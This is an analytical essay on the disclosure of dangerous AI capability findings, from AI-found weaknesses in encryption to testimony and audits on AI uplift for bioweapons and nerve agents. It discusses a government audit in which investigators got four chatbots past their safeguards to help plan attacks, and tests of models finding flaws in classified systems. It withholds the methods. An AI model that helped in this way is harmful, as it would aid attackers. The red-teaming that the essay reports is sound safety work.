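The two descriptions can both be true. Intelligence services already copy encrypted traffic they can't read and store it until they can. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains this practice, which is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". If a weakness becomes usable in 2029, a diplomatic cable sent this week is at risk, but a card payment probably isn't. Replacing cryptography also takes years, so an attack that is years away can already be urgent for the people who maintain the systems. The NSA addressed its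 advisory to people who guard long-lived secrets, while the joint statement was also meant for everyone else.

But when officials denied in the joint statement that the threat was "immediate and widespread," they did not rule out an immediate threat to a few. A reader could not tell whether they meant an attack that nobody can yet carry out or one that a rich government could already use against a handful of targets.

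That night Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies said they supported the move to post-quantum cryptography and were helping others with it. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, posted the statement. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had been briefed and urged people not to ignore the warning. His remark made the warning more credible, since Cloudflare would do much of the work of any migration. It also showed that knowledge of the matter had spread beyond the AI companies and the government, though it did not show how much he had learned.

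OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves on Saturday 5 December. In a joint statement, they said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and were not "an immediate threat to the public". The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

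### How the gaps filled in

None of these statements named an algorithm, but a careful reader could narrow the possibilities considerably within four days, partly because of the advice to migrate to the post-quantum standards. Migration mainly replaces public-key cryptography and leaves in place most of the ciphers that scramble the data itself. If migration fixes the problem, the weakness is probably in RSA, elliptic curves or something closely related. OpenAI and Anthropic also ruled out Guillemet's third rumour as an explanation when they cleared the post-quantum standards.

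On 3 December, Mowshowitz records, Google and Mozilla announced that they were moving away from P-256, a very widely used elliptic curve. Experts had already told the Wall Street Journal that 256-bit elliptic curves were a likely worry. The announcement doesn't confirm their suspicion, because quantum computers also threaten P-256, which gave the companies another reason to replace it. But Google is reportedly one of the companies that told the government about its progress, so what it replaces first is better evidence than an outsider's guess.

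Information about the size of the effect came from the press. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken any encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. That also suggests an attack that runs on ordinary computers, since nobody can buy a large quantum computer.

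| Date | Who spoke or acted | What outsiders could learn about the withheld weaknesses | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November | Aaronson | AI companies have results that will break some cryptography now in use | 1, part of 2 |
| 2 December | US agencies | Companies reported unknown weaknesses; the threat is "significant" but not "immediate and widespread" | Part of 2, a vague 3 |
| 3 December | Google and Mozilla | Both are moving away from one elliptic curve | More of 2, by inference |
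| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each found the weaknesses separately; the fault is mathematical; the post-quantum standards are unaffected | More of 2 |
| 6 December | VandeHei | The companies have not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power | 3, in words only |

The companies' own timetable belongs on this list too. They had planned to take several more years to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but said they would now finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They are among the few organisations that know how serious the weaknesses are, so a foreign intelligence service could use the pace of their move to estimate how long the old cryptography will last.

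Outsiders could not check the central claim, because the companies offered nothing like the zero-knowledge proof that Google had published with its quantum estimates. The public had to rely on people who had seen the evidence. The most useful confirmation came from Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that there was no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The companies' joint statement also made the claim more credible, because they are fierce rivals and neither had much reason to vouch for the other's achievement.

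### What the government did with the secret

Long before the public warning, the private reports led the NSA to ask the companies to hold back their research in this area, though accounts of the request differ. The New York Times reported that the agency wanted them to suspend it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the agency wanted only small, well-defined teams to do such work, in close contact with its own staff. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and build on it.

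In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They said they test their models' skill at breaking codes to learn what the models can do before release, and because defenders gain time when their side finds a weakness first. The statement reads like a reply to the NSA's request and suggests that the companies are still running such tests. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models so that users can't get help with new attacks on common cryptography.

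VandeHei reports that the government's concern led the NSA to warn the public sooner than even the companies had expected. It is unclear how much the rumours also hurried the warning. By 2 December, a version of the story worse than the truth had been circulating for a week. An official deciding whether to speak had to compare a short, accurate warning with what people already believed, and silence was less attractive than it had been in October.

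Congress had heard less than the executive branch, which had been discussing with OpenAI and Anthropic for months whether advanced models might break encryption. On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers appeared, the Democratic representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee for a classified briefing with the two companies and federal agencies. MeriTalk reports that they wanted to know about the same risk, and what agencies would need to protect their networks.

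### Prices and nerves

The Tech Portal reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. Owners of cryptocurrency had particular reason to worry, because an attacker who could work out a private key from a public one could empty the wallet it controls, and no bank would reverse the payment. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received an advance copy of the lattice research, announced before publication that it did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they work today. He wrote that he did so to calm economic uncertainty.

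We can learn little about the effect from share prices. Anthropic's had already jumped on 30 November before the papers came out that evening, so traders can at most have been reacting to rumours about them. Amodei's news of a delayed model the same day may explain the rise just as well.

Jokers and prominent people kept the confusion going after the official statements. Elon Musk issued a warning early on 3 December, then said on 4 December that there was no immediate risk. The same day, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive convicted of fraud, claimed there was a proof of P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers could efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny it, and because he has now denied one rumor, any later refusal to comment will reveal more.

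### The case for naming the algorithm

Most of the early criticism concerned the lattice results. Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The phrase in the headline came from Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company. Elliot Glazer, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought a paper of this kind had never needed to be kept secret, and that everyone who kept the secret for weeks had caused needless panic.

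The critics have a good case on the lattice papers. Anthropic already believed that the attack threatened no real system, and one sentence saying so on 29 November would have done it no harm and spared many people a night of worry. Giving reviewers two weeks is easier to defend, because Anthropic was making a claim about the standards that the whole internet is moving to, and a mistake could have led organisations to stop migrating. Readers had an independent assessment on the same evening that the papers came out. Mowshowitz replies that the critics took one harmless result as proof that nothing was going on, and that two days later they turned out to be wrong.

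Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made the more serious complaint after the government's warning. He wanted the people who knew to name the affected algorithms and say how large the effect was. That would give the second and third levels of detail in full while keeping the method secret, as Google did with its quantum circuits.

For a typical bank, the missing details would affect the order of the migration more than the end result. The post-quantum standards replace both RSA and elliptic curves, so the advice is the same whichever of them is weak. The details matter more to organisations that can't migrate in time. If only elliptic curves were affected, a manufacturer whose devices support both systems might use RSA for a year or two as a stopgap. If an attack weakened RSA without breaking it, longer keys might be enough for a while. Blockchains are in a harder position, because thousands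 of independent parties have to agree to a change and the owners of old wallets may never move their money. Buterin therefore had more reason than most people to demand the details.

Knowing the size of the effect would also help managers who have to defend a budget. "Significant" could mean that an attack costs a billion dollars or ten thousand, and a finance director will treat those very differently.

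But the companies and the government had reasons besides embarrassment to withhold the details. Publishing the algorithm's name and the size of the effect might have helped others find the weaknesses, as Google's figures probably helped Schrottenloher. The search could be even faster in this case, because AI models made the discoveries. A rival developer that learned the algorithm's name could leave its own best model working on that problem. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would also be usable as soon as somebody could pay for the computing.

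Naming the affected encryption carries less risk than publishing the size of the effect, though. By 3 December anyone following the news could guess at elliptic curves or RSA, and a competent attacker would try both. Withholding the name after that gave little protection and left honest administrators guessing. Nobody has published a figure for the size of the effect, and an attacker could use one to judge whether an attack is worth an enormous computing bill. If the companies were to concede half of Buterin's demand, the name would be the better half, unless the weakness lies somewhere the public clues don't point to, in which case the vague wording has worked better than it appears to have done.

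The companies also departed from the usual security practice of coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay, often about three months. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first step by telling the government, but they have not said when, or whether, they will publish the rest. A fixed delay would be hard to set because nobody can repair a mathematical problem that turns out to be easier than people thought, the way a company can update its own software. Every organisation that relies on the problem has to replace it separately.

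### Who has moved, and who may be looking

The companies' new timetable is the most striking change so far, but it is weak evidence that the public warning worked, because OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the findings and would have hurried without the warning. Their haste shows how seriously they take the weaknesses. A fairer test is whether hospitals, city governments and ordinary firms, who know only what they read, now replace their systems earlier than they otherwise would have, but it is too soon to tell after a few days. Mozilla's decision about P-256 is somewhat better evidence, since no report names Mozilla among the companies that made the discoveries, though it may have been briefed on them.

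Even later, it will be hard to separate the warning's effect from other pressures. The federal deadlines date from June. Infosecurity Magazine notes that a paper of 23 November had already used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient, which is another reason to hurry. The lattice results changed nothing in Britain. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that the target dates there are still 2028 for planning, 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest. If a large organisation finishes in 2029 instead of 2031, even its managers may not know which announcement persuaded them.

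No one has publicly reproduced the weaknesses or used them in an attack, but knowledge of them may still have spread, since a government that found them would keep quiet and use them to read its stored traffic. The reports have certainly encouraged rivals to look. Rivals now know that the weaknesses exist and that two companies found them separately within months of each other, which suggests that a strong enough model will find them again. OpenAI and Anthropic used the likelihood of rediscovery to argue that research should continue, and a rival government could use it to argue for starting its own. However, few organisations have the model and the computing power to do the search.

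Some of that encouragement would have reached rivals anyway. In November, anyone could read a rumour on Aaronson's blog about a fast way to factor any number, which was more exciting than anything the companies have since confirmed. The official statements made the story more believable and less dramatic. If the companies eventually publish, it may become clearer whether the statements drew in more rivals than the rumour alone would have, because other teams will then have a reason to say when they began looking and whether they got there first.

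## How have unpublished findings fared in hearings and expert meetings?

The encryption warnings are only days old, so nobody can yet say what they achieved. There is more evidence on five other cases, from 2021 to November 2026. In each, someone told policymakers about a dangerous AI capability based on tests the policymakers had not seen.

### Nerve agents at a Swiss conference

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, has helped run the Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences since 2014. At these conferences, scientists and company researchers meet officials who work on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The organisers pick speakers whose research might affect those treaties, and the invitation often prompts the speakers to think about misuse before they come.

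One speaker in 2021 worked for a company that used a machine-learning model to design medicines. His team had changed the model to select for predicted toxicity instead of against it. The model proposed about 40,000 molecules in under six hours. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that these included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents ever made, and thousands of similar molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The team published a paper about the experiment in 2022.

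*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review, notes that the paper left out operational details. The team thus gave the first three levels of detail in full and withheld the working materials. The method was harder to withhold because its main idea fits into one sentence. A drug-design model has to estimate toxicity to avoid it, so a specialist who heard only that such a model had proposed nerve agents could have guessed what the team had changed.

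The audience could judge whether the account was plausible, but not whether the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. Nobody had made one, and a laboratory that tried would have been producing a possible nerve agent. The model also generated VX, which was a partial check, since a model that rediscovers a real weapon is searching among roughly the right kinds of molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* sensibly says that the team showed how easy it was to redirect the model, but not that any particular new molecule was toxic.

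Brackmann and colleagues, who work on arms control at Spiez and in Zurich, described the result as a wake-up call but saw limits to its significance. Chemists already know how to make the traditional nerve agents, and some of the routes have been published, so an attacker has little reason to develop a new one. The existing ban also covers any new compound used as a weapon. One of these critics, Cédric Invernizzi, had co-written the drug-discovery team's paper, which makes their doubts more persuasive.

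The talk led to no reported change in either treaty. But the series of meetings had one advantage over a hearing because it returned to old subjects. Participants had once feared that 3D printing would let people get round export controls on weapons equipment. When later meetings came back to the question, the technology had not developed that way.

### Amodei's biological tests

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee about six months of unpublished tests at Anthropic. The company and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, which require expertise that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that in two to three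 years models would fill in all of them, unless developers added safeguards.

He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". The senators learned the domain and heard the size of the effect described in words, but they did not learn which steps the models could fill in, how often the models succeeded, or how well people did without them. He offered a more detailed private briefing to any senator who wanted one. Anthropic had already briefed several government officials and private research institutes, and he said they had all found the results disquieting.

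A briefing would have told a senator more, but it would still have been Anthropic's account of Anthropic's tests. The forecast was even harder to assess. Amodei measured the power of an AI system, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He said that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. At the slow end, that comes to

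2 × 1.41 × 2 = 5.7 times a year, or 32 times in two years

and at the fast end to

5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year, or 8,000 times in three years

His figures implied an increase of anywhere from 32-fold to 8,000-fold, and he gave no rule for converting that into steps of a laboratory procedure. The forecast depended on his judgement, although he called it a straightforward extrapolation.

The executive branch acted within months. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the White House issued an executive order in late October telling the government to create guardrails on using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials, and that Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" two days later. This can't be credited to the testimony alone, because OpenAI and several think tanks had voiced the same worry, and the head of the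 RAND Corporation had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March. The private briefings may have had more influence than the hearing, but they left no public record.

Congress was slower to act. Testifying before a House subcommittee in December 2025, Pannu (2025) was still asking Congress to pass a law on gene synthesis, which means making genetic material to order.

### Llama 2, anthrax and YouTube

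In September 2023 most of the Senate attended a closed forum with about two dozen technology leaders. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day that Tristan Harris, co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, had described a test in which his organisation got Llama 2, a model anyone could download from Meta, to explain how to create dangerous biological compounds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, replied that people could already find such instructions on the public internet.

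Two senators who were there later told a reporter that the subject was anthrax and that Zuckerberg had mentioned YouTube. Harris replied that no such guides came up on YouTube, and that Llama 2's answer would be more detailed even if they did.

No account of the meeting describes Harris showing the senators the model's answer or an expert's opinion of it. This matters because a model can write instructions that look thorough but don't work. Seven weeks earlier, Amodei had told the Senate that current models were unreliable at the difficult steps, and Llama 2 was weaker than Anthropic's best model. It probably could not have produced a complete working guide unless the steps were easy to find elsewhere, in which case Zuckerberg was right. The model might still have saved a beginner a lot of time by gathering scattered information and answering questions about it, but neither Harris nor Zuckerberg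 offered evidence on this.

In principle this was the easiest of the five findings to check, since anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. But a senator listening to two confident men could not check it during the forum. By the senators' account, nobody pressed the matter and the discussion moved on.

The accounts also disagree about how the audience reacted. One senator remembered the exchange as one of the few moments that caught people's attention. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a partly machine-written summary of a Politico story, says Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search while the audience laughed. Harris's own podcast, Your Undivided Attention, confirms that he criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, but does not settle whether the audience laughed. Because the meeting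 was closed, specialists who might have tested the claim could not attend, yet the argument still reached the press.

The forum did not lead to a fix either. Anthropic had responded to its own tests by changing the model it ran and adding systems to catch misuse. Meta could not recall copies of Llama 2 already downloaded, so a warning about that model could affect only the company's later releases.

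### Were the biological warnings right?

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. He was, if anything, too cautious about models' knowledge, since OpenAI's o3 had overtaken most expert virologists by April 2025. He had also told the senators that models able to supply the missing knowledge could greatly widen the range of people capable of a large attack. But mid-2025 models gave novices no clear practical advantage in Active Site's laboratory trial, so beginners, at least, were missing more than knowledge.

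The trial does not refute his forecast. It tested models from the very start of the period he named, and an attacker might have training that the novices lacked. He also made the forecast conditional on a lack of safeguards, and the companies have since added some, so the absence of an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence about whether he was right. A prediction of "substantial risk" is also hard to disprove.

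The other two warnings have less support. The drug-discovery team's molecules remain untested. Harris's claim was probably too strong for Llama 2, whose abilities matter little now that anyone can download far more capable models.

### Did Mythos break in?

At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

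Later that month an anonymous US official gave AP a milder account. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested the systems together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. Mythos had found some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

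A vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and exploiting it means using the flaw to get in or do damage. An attacker who finds a flaw may still have to get past other defences, and some flaws turn out to be useless. The official said only that finding a flaw quickly is not the same as using it quickly, not that Mythos had failed to break in. People outside the test cannot tell whether the model got in later, whether Rudd or Warner described the result loosely, or whether the official also wanted to calm people down.

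Even the phrase "almost all" is hard to interpret, because neither man said how many systems the agencies had tested, how serious the flaws were, or how much access the testers gave the model at the start. Unlike members of the intelligence committees, most people who heard the remark could not ask for a classified answer.

The remark also carried a risk that the other cases did not, because it concerned the government's own networks. It gave foreign intelligence services a senior senator's word that an AI model could find a way into nearly all American classified systems within hours, though they surely already assumed those systems had flaws. It is unclear from either account whether the operators had fixed the flaws by then. Few outsiders could act on the news directly, since Anthropic let only a small group of vetted customers use Mythos.

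The day after the hearing, the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for everyone. AP does not link the order to Warner's remark, and officials probably needed more than a day to prepare it. More than 100 security experts and executives then asked the government to reverse the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, Warner's account was a better argument for fixing the systems than for restricting one company's model.

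### The audit of four chatbots

The most thorough of the five disclosures came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

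All four services resisted somewhat, such as by refusing requests or removing information. But in less than 12 hours, each provided information that could help an attacker, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's summary of the report.

GAO finished the report on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It withheld the prompts, the methods for bypassing the safeguards and the instructions for the attacks, and it labelled the results Platform A to Platform D. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release it (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). He thought staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

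Readers could not repeat the tests, but GAO had done some checking. Its investigators visited sites and consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander who said the device would detonate. The investigators also found mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported that one plan named a date when the expected event was not taking place, and that others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. GAO called the plans "largely viable" but had not tested every instruction.

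The four developers took the report seriously, but two of them disputed parts of it. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison with people working without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistics and that platforms that had faced different scenarios could not be compared. Anthropic could not verify the findings, and in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for enough detail to reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Withholding the prompts from the public protects people, but the developer needs them to fix the weakness.

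OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so the complaint has some merit. OpenAI also ran the requests behind 325 responses through its newer GPT-6 Astra model. It said the new model refused the requests that had led to three responses OpenAI considered below its standards.

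Three bad responses out of several hundred may sound like a good record, but an attacker can keep asking. If each request had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one in 300 requests would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

Walsh made a similar point about one company, which told GAO that about two-thirds of the agency's prompts had produced refusals or harmless answers, and that the model had redirected others to something safer. The investigators still obtained the answers they were seeking.

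The audit makes no recommendations because it examined private products instead of a government agency. Hassan, who takes over the Senate's homeland security committee in January, has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI safety, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). She is also considering requiring more rigorous testing. The audit is therefore one of the few disclosures here with a traceable effect on a legislature's plans, though Hassan had commissioned it and needed little persuading.

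### Compared with what?

GAO's summary says the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months", but GAO had timed only the chatbots, not anyone working without them. When Anthropic objected to the missing comparison, the agency replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. A chatbot adds little to the danger if a person with a search engine can make such a plan in two days, but a great deal if that person needs six weeks.

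Testers use "uplift" for the difference between results with and without AI, and "baseline" for the results without it. None of the five audiences received a measured baseline, and each needed a different comparison.

| Episode | What the listeners heard | What they needed to compare it with | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiez conference | A model proposed thousands of possible nerve agents | The difficulty of making a known nerve agent | Critics' judgement that known agents are easier |
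| Senate hearing, July 2023 | Models fill in some difficult steps | The same people using books and search engines | A statement that books and Google lack some of the knowledge |
| Closed Senate forum | Llama 2 explains how to make anthrax | The same person searching the web | Zuckerberg's assertion that the web is enough |
| Warner's remark | Mythos broke into systems in hours | Human testers and other AI models | "Not in weeks", with no source for the weeks |
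| GAO audit | Chatbots helped to plan attacks in under 12 hours | Investigators without a chatbot | "Weeks or months", with no measurement |

A finding does not always need a baseline. GAO wanted to know whether popular chatbots could help an attacker despite their safeguards, and one success is enough to show that they can. The owners of the classified systems had to fix the flaws whether or not a human could have found them as quickly. A baseline is essential when somebody uses a finding to argue for restricting a model, because the restriction helps only if attackers are worse off without the model.

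Zuckerberg's reply needed evidence as much as Harris's claim did. Saying that the information is already online amounts to claiming that the uplift is close to zero. But someone relying on the web has to find the pages, put them in order and work out which ones are wrong. GAO accepted that its chatbots had supplied nothing new, but still considered their help dangerous because the chatbots had done that work.

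Measuring uplift takes many participants, which helps explain why speakers seldom have a figure. Suppose 30% of people can complete a task with a search engine and 50% can do it with a chatbot. A tester needs about 93 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. GAO ran four tests. Even if all four had used the same platform and scenario, four successes in four attempts would have been compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 5%.

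### What retelling does to a finding

At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei said that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) left out those last four words, which were easy to cut because they came at the end of his sentence. Its reporter added that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, so readers got the caveat in another form.

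Amodei's forecast had changed before he spoke. His written statement gave a timeline of two to three years and described a risk that depended on safeguards. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had read the written statements, and he said in his opening remarks that a number of the witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, or possibly less.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* repeated Warner's remark as a reported breach, though it noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed it. Mail.ru's *Economist* (2026), a Russian story, replaces the systems with the NSA's secret archives and gives the date of the public hearing as the date of a briefing at which Rudd told Warner the news. People had been reading about a break-in for days before the official explained that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities.

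Hassan summed up the GAO report by saying that a terrorist could log on and leave within 12 hours with "a concrete playbook for how to carry out a deadly attack". The auditors had been more careful, saying that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and that the success of a real attack would depend on many other factors. FedScoop also got a smaller detail wrong, reporting that two chatbots had suggested drone attacks on the grid, when GAO's table lists one attack with a drone and one with firearms.

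Most of these changes made the finding more alarming. The story of the laughing senators made it less so, by turning an open question about Llama 2 into a joke that mocked Harris. Some of the errors are also easier to correct than others. Amodei's written testimony and GAO's report are public, so a reader who doubts a headline can look up the original wording. Warner was repeating something he had heard in private, and the public has no document to compare with his words. The only correction came from an official who would not be named.

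### Did the disclosures help an attacker?

No report links an attack or attempted attack to any of these five disclosures. This offers only limited reassurance, because a criminal who got an idea from a hearing would have no reason to mention it, and an intelligence service would take care not to.

The drug-discovery team took the greatest risk of spreading a new idea. Many companies and universities already had the kind of model its experiment required, and knowing what the team did gave a specialist most of what they needed to repeat it. But an attacker with a list of predicted molecules would still have to do the hard and dangerous chemistry, and one who could do that could make an older nerve agent instead.

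The GAO report reached many more people, most of them with no special skill. Anyone who saw the headlines learned that four services on their phones would help plan an attack if the user persisted. The auditors withheld how to get past the safeguards, but they could not avoid telling would-be attackers that it was worth trying. The public had already seen many reports of chatbots giving forbidden answers, so the news probably added little encouragement. The report also gave the developers a new reason to tighten their safeguards, and all four told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests.

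## How should a participant weigh the two sides, and who should decide?

Christiano's guess that sharing does 5 to 10 times as much good as harm left out misuse, so the researcher in the closed meeting has to compare for herself the harm that a better rule would prevent with the harm that wider spread would cause, each multiplied by its probability. She needs a separate comparison for each level of detail and each audience, because a figure that is safe to give a dozen officials may not be safe in a public transcript.

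As with Google's quantum circuits, she should count only the harm done in the time by which she brings the capability forward.

### A worked example

Suppose attackers would obtain the capability in twelve months if the participant said nothing, and a protective rule takes eight months to write and bring into force. The officials will start writing the rule now if she persuades them, and otherwise only when the attacks begin. Attackers do 10 units of harm a month without the rule and 4 with it.

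If she stays silent, the attacks begin in month 12 and the rule arrives in month 20, which leaves eight months without protection. If she persuades the officials, the rule is ready before the attacks start and prevents 6 units a month during those eight months. She puts her chance of persuading them at 25%. She also expects her answer to bring the attacks forward by a month. That adds only 4 units, because officials who ignored her would also react a month sooner. The sum is

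(0.25 × 6 × 8) − (4 × 1) = 12 − 4 = 8

so she should speak. In general:

harm avoided = chance of persuading × monthly harm the rule prevents × months of extra protection

harm added = monthly harm the rule can't prevent × months brought forward

The months of extra protection are either the time the rule takes or the time left until the attacks begin, whichever is shorter.

The answer reverses if she brings the attacks forward by more than three months, if her chance of persuading anyone is below about 8%, or if the rule prevents less than a third of the harm. It also reverses if the rule takes less than about eleven weeks, because officials who can act that fast lose little by waiting. A slow legislature is a reason to speak early, because even if the rule took two years, an early start would give the public eleven extra months of protection.

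Her guess about the attackers' progress matters less than it seems when they are close. If they were two months away and her hint saved them one of those months, she should keep quiet. But a hint that would save them a month if they were twelve months away would probably save only days if they were nearly done. If the hint always cuts the remaining time by a twelfth, speaking is the better choice unless the attackers would otherwise have needed more than three years.

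With invented but plausible guesses for other levels and audiences, the same sum gives:

| What she tells, and where | Chance of persuading | Months brought forward | Harm avoided | Harm added | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, closed meeting | 5% | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | +2.4 |
| Size of the effect, closed meeting | 25% | 1 | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Method, closed meeting | 30% | 3 | 14.4 | 12 | +2.4 |
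| Working materials, closed meeting | 30% | 6 | 10.8 | 24 | −13.2 |
| Size of the effect, public hearing | 35% | 3 | 16.8 | 12 | +4.8 |
| Working materials, public hearing | 35% | 12 | 0 | 48 | −48 |

The middle of the scale does best because officials learn most of what they need from the size of the effect, while attackers gain most from what is disclosed beyond that. Nobody has measured any of these inputs for a real hearing. The calculation is still useful because two people who disagree about whether to speak can find out whether they disagree about how much officials would learn or how much attackers would gain. But it deals badly with rare disasters. If the 4 units a month is an average that includes a small chance of an epidemic, a modest error in that chance could outweigh everything else.

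### Whose discovery counts

The twelve months in the example are the time attackers would need without help from anyone like her. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that a researcher may count the chance that attackers will discover something themselves or hear it from one another, but should ignore the chance that another researcher will soon publish it. They want her to ask which decision she would like the whole field to make, because otherwise ten teams could each justify publishing by expecting one of the other nine to do so.

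This can reverse the result. Suppose attackers would need three years on their own, and twelve months was only her guess at when another tester would publish. If she speaks and the attacks start in month 11, Shevlane and Dafoe would attribute 25 months of attacks to her instead of one. Speaking would then add 100 units of harm and still avoid 12.

The rule is too strict when someone else is certain to publish. If a rival developer has announced a launch date, her silence delays the spread by a month at most. The rule makes more sense among evaluators who know each other and reason alike, because if she holds back, the others probably will too.

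Shevlane and Dafoe also explain when the same knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They wrote after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019, when people on both sides of the argument borrowed ideas from computer security. In that field, disclosure often helps defenders because a programmer can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to everyone.

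In most other fields, publication doesn't help defenders as much. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. A uranium centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker against nuclear attack. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. But they considered only security and left out benefits such as holding laboratories to account, which is much of the purpose of a hearing.

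The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who is in that zone depends on the level of detail. A scientific insight helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, while code helps people who could never have written it. Leaving out the attack code therefore keeps amateurs from using the researcher's finding, but it doesn't stop an intelligence service.

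Her finding is harder to defend against than a software flaw because it concerns a model's skill at finding flaws, which no single patch can remove. But the official is writing a rule for a few developers, not trying to patch every network, and a few companies can adopt a remedy quickly. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that anyone can already download.

### Ten people with one secret

So far the sum has treated the researcher as the only person with a decision to make. Her colleagues, the developer's staff and any officials they have briefed can speak too, which is where the unilateralist's curse comes in. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, assume that each person estimates the true value of an action with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose disclosure would do more harm than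 good, and each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one of them discloses is

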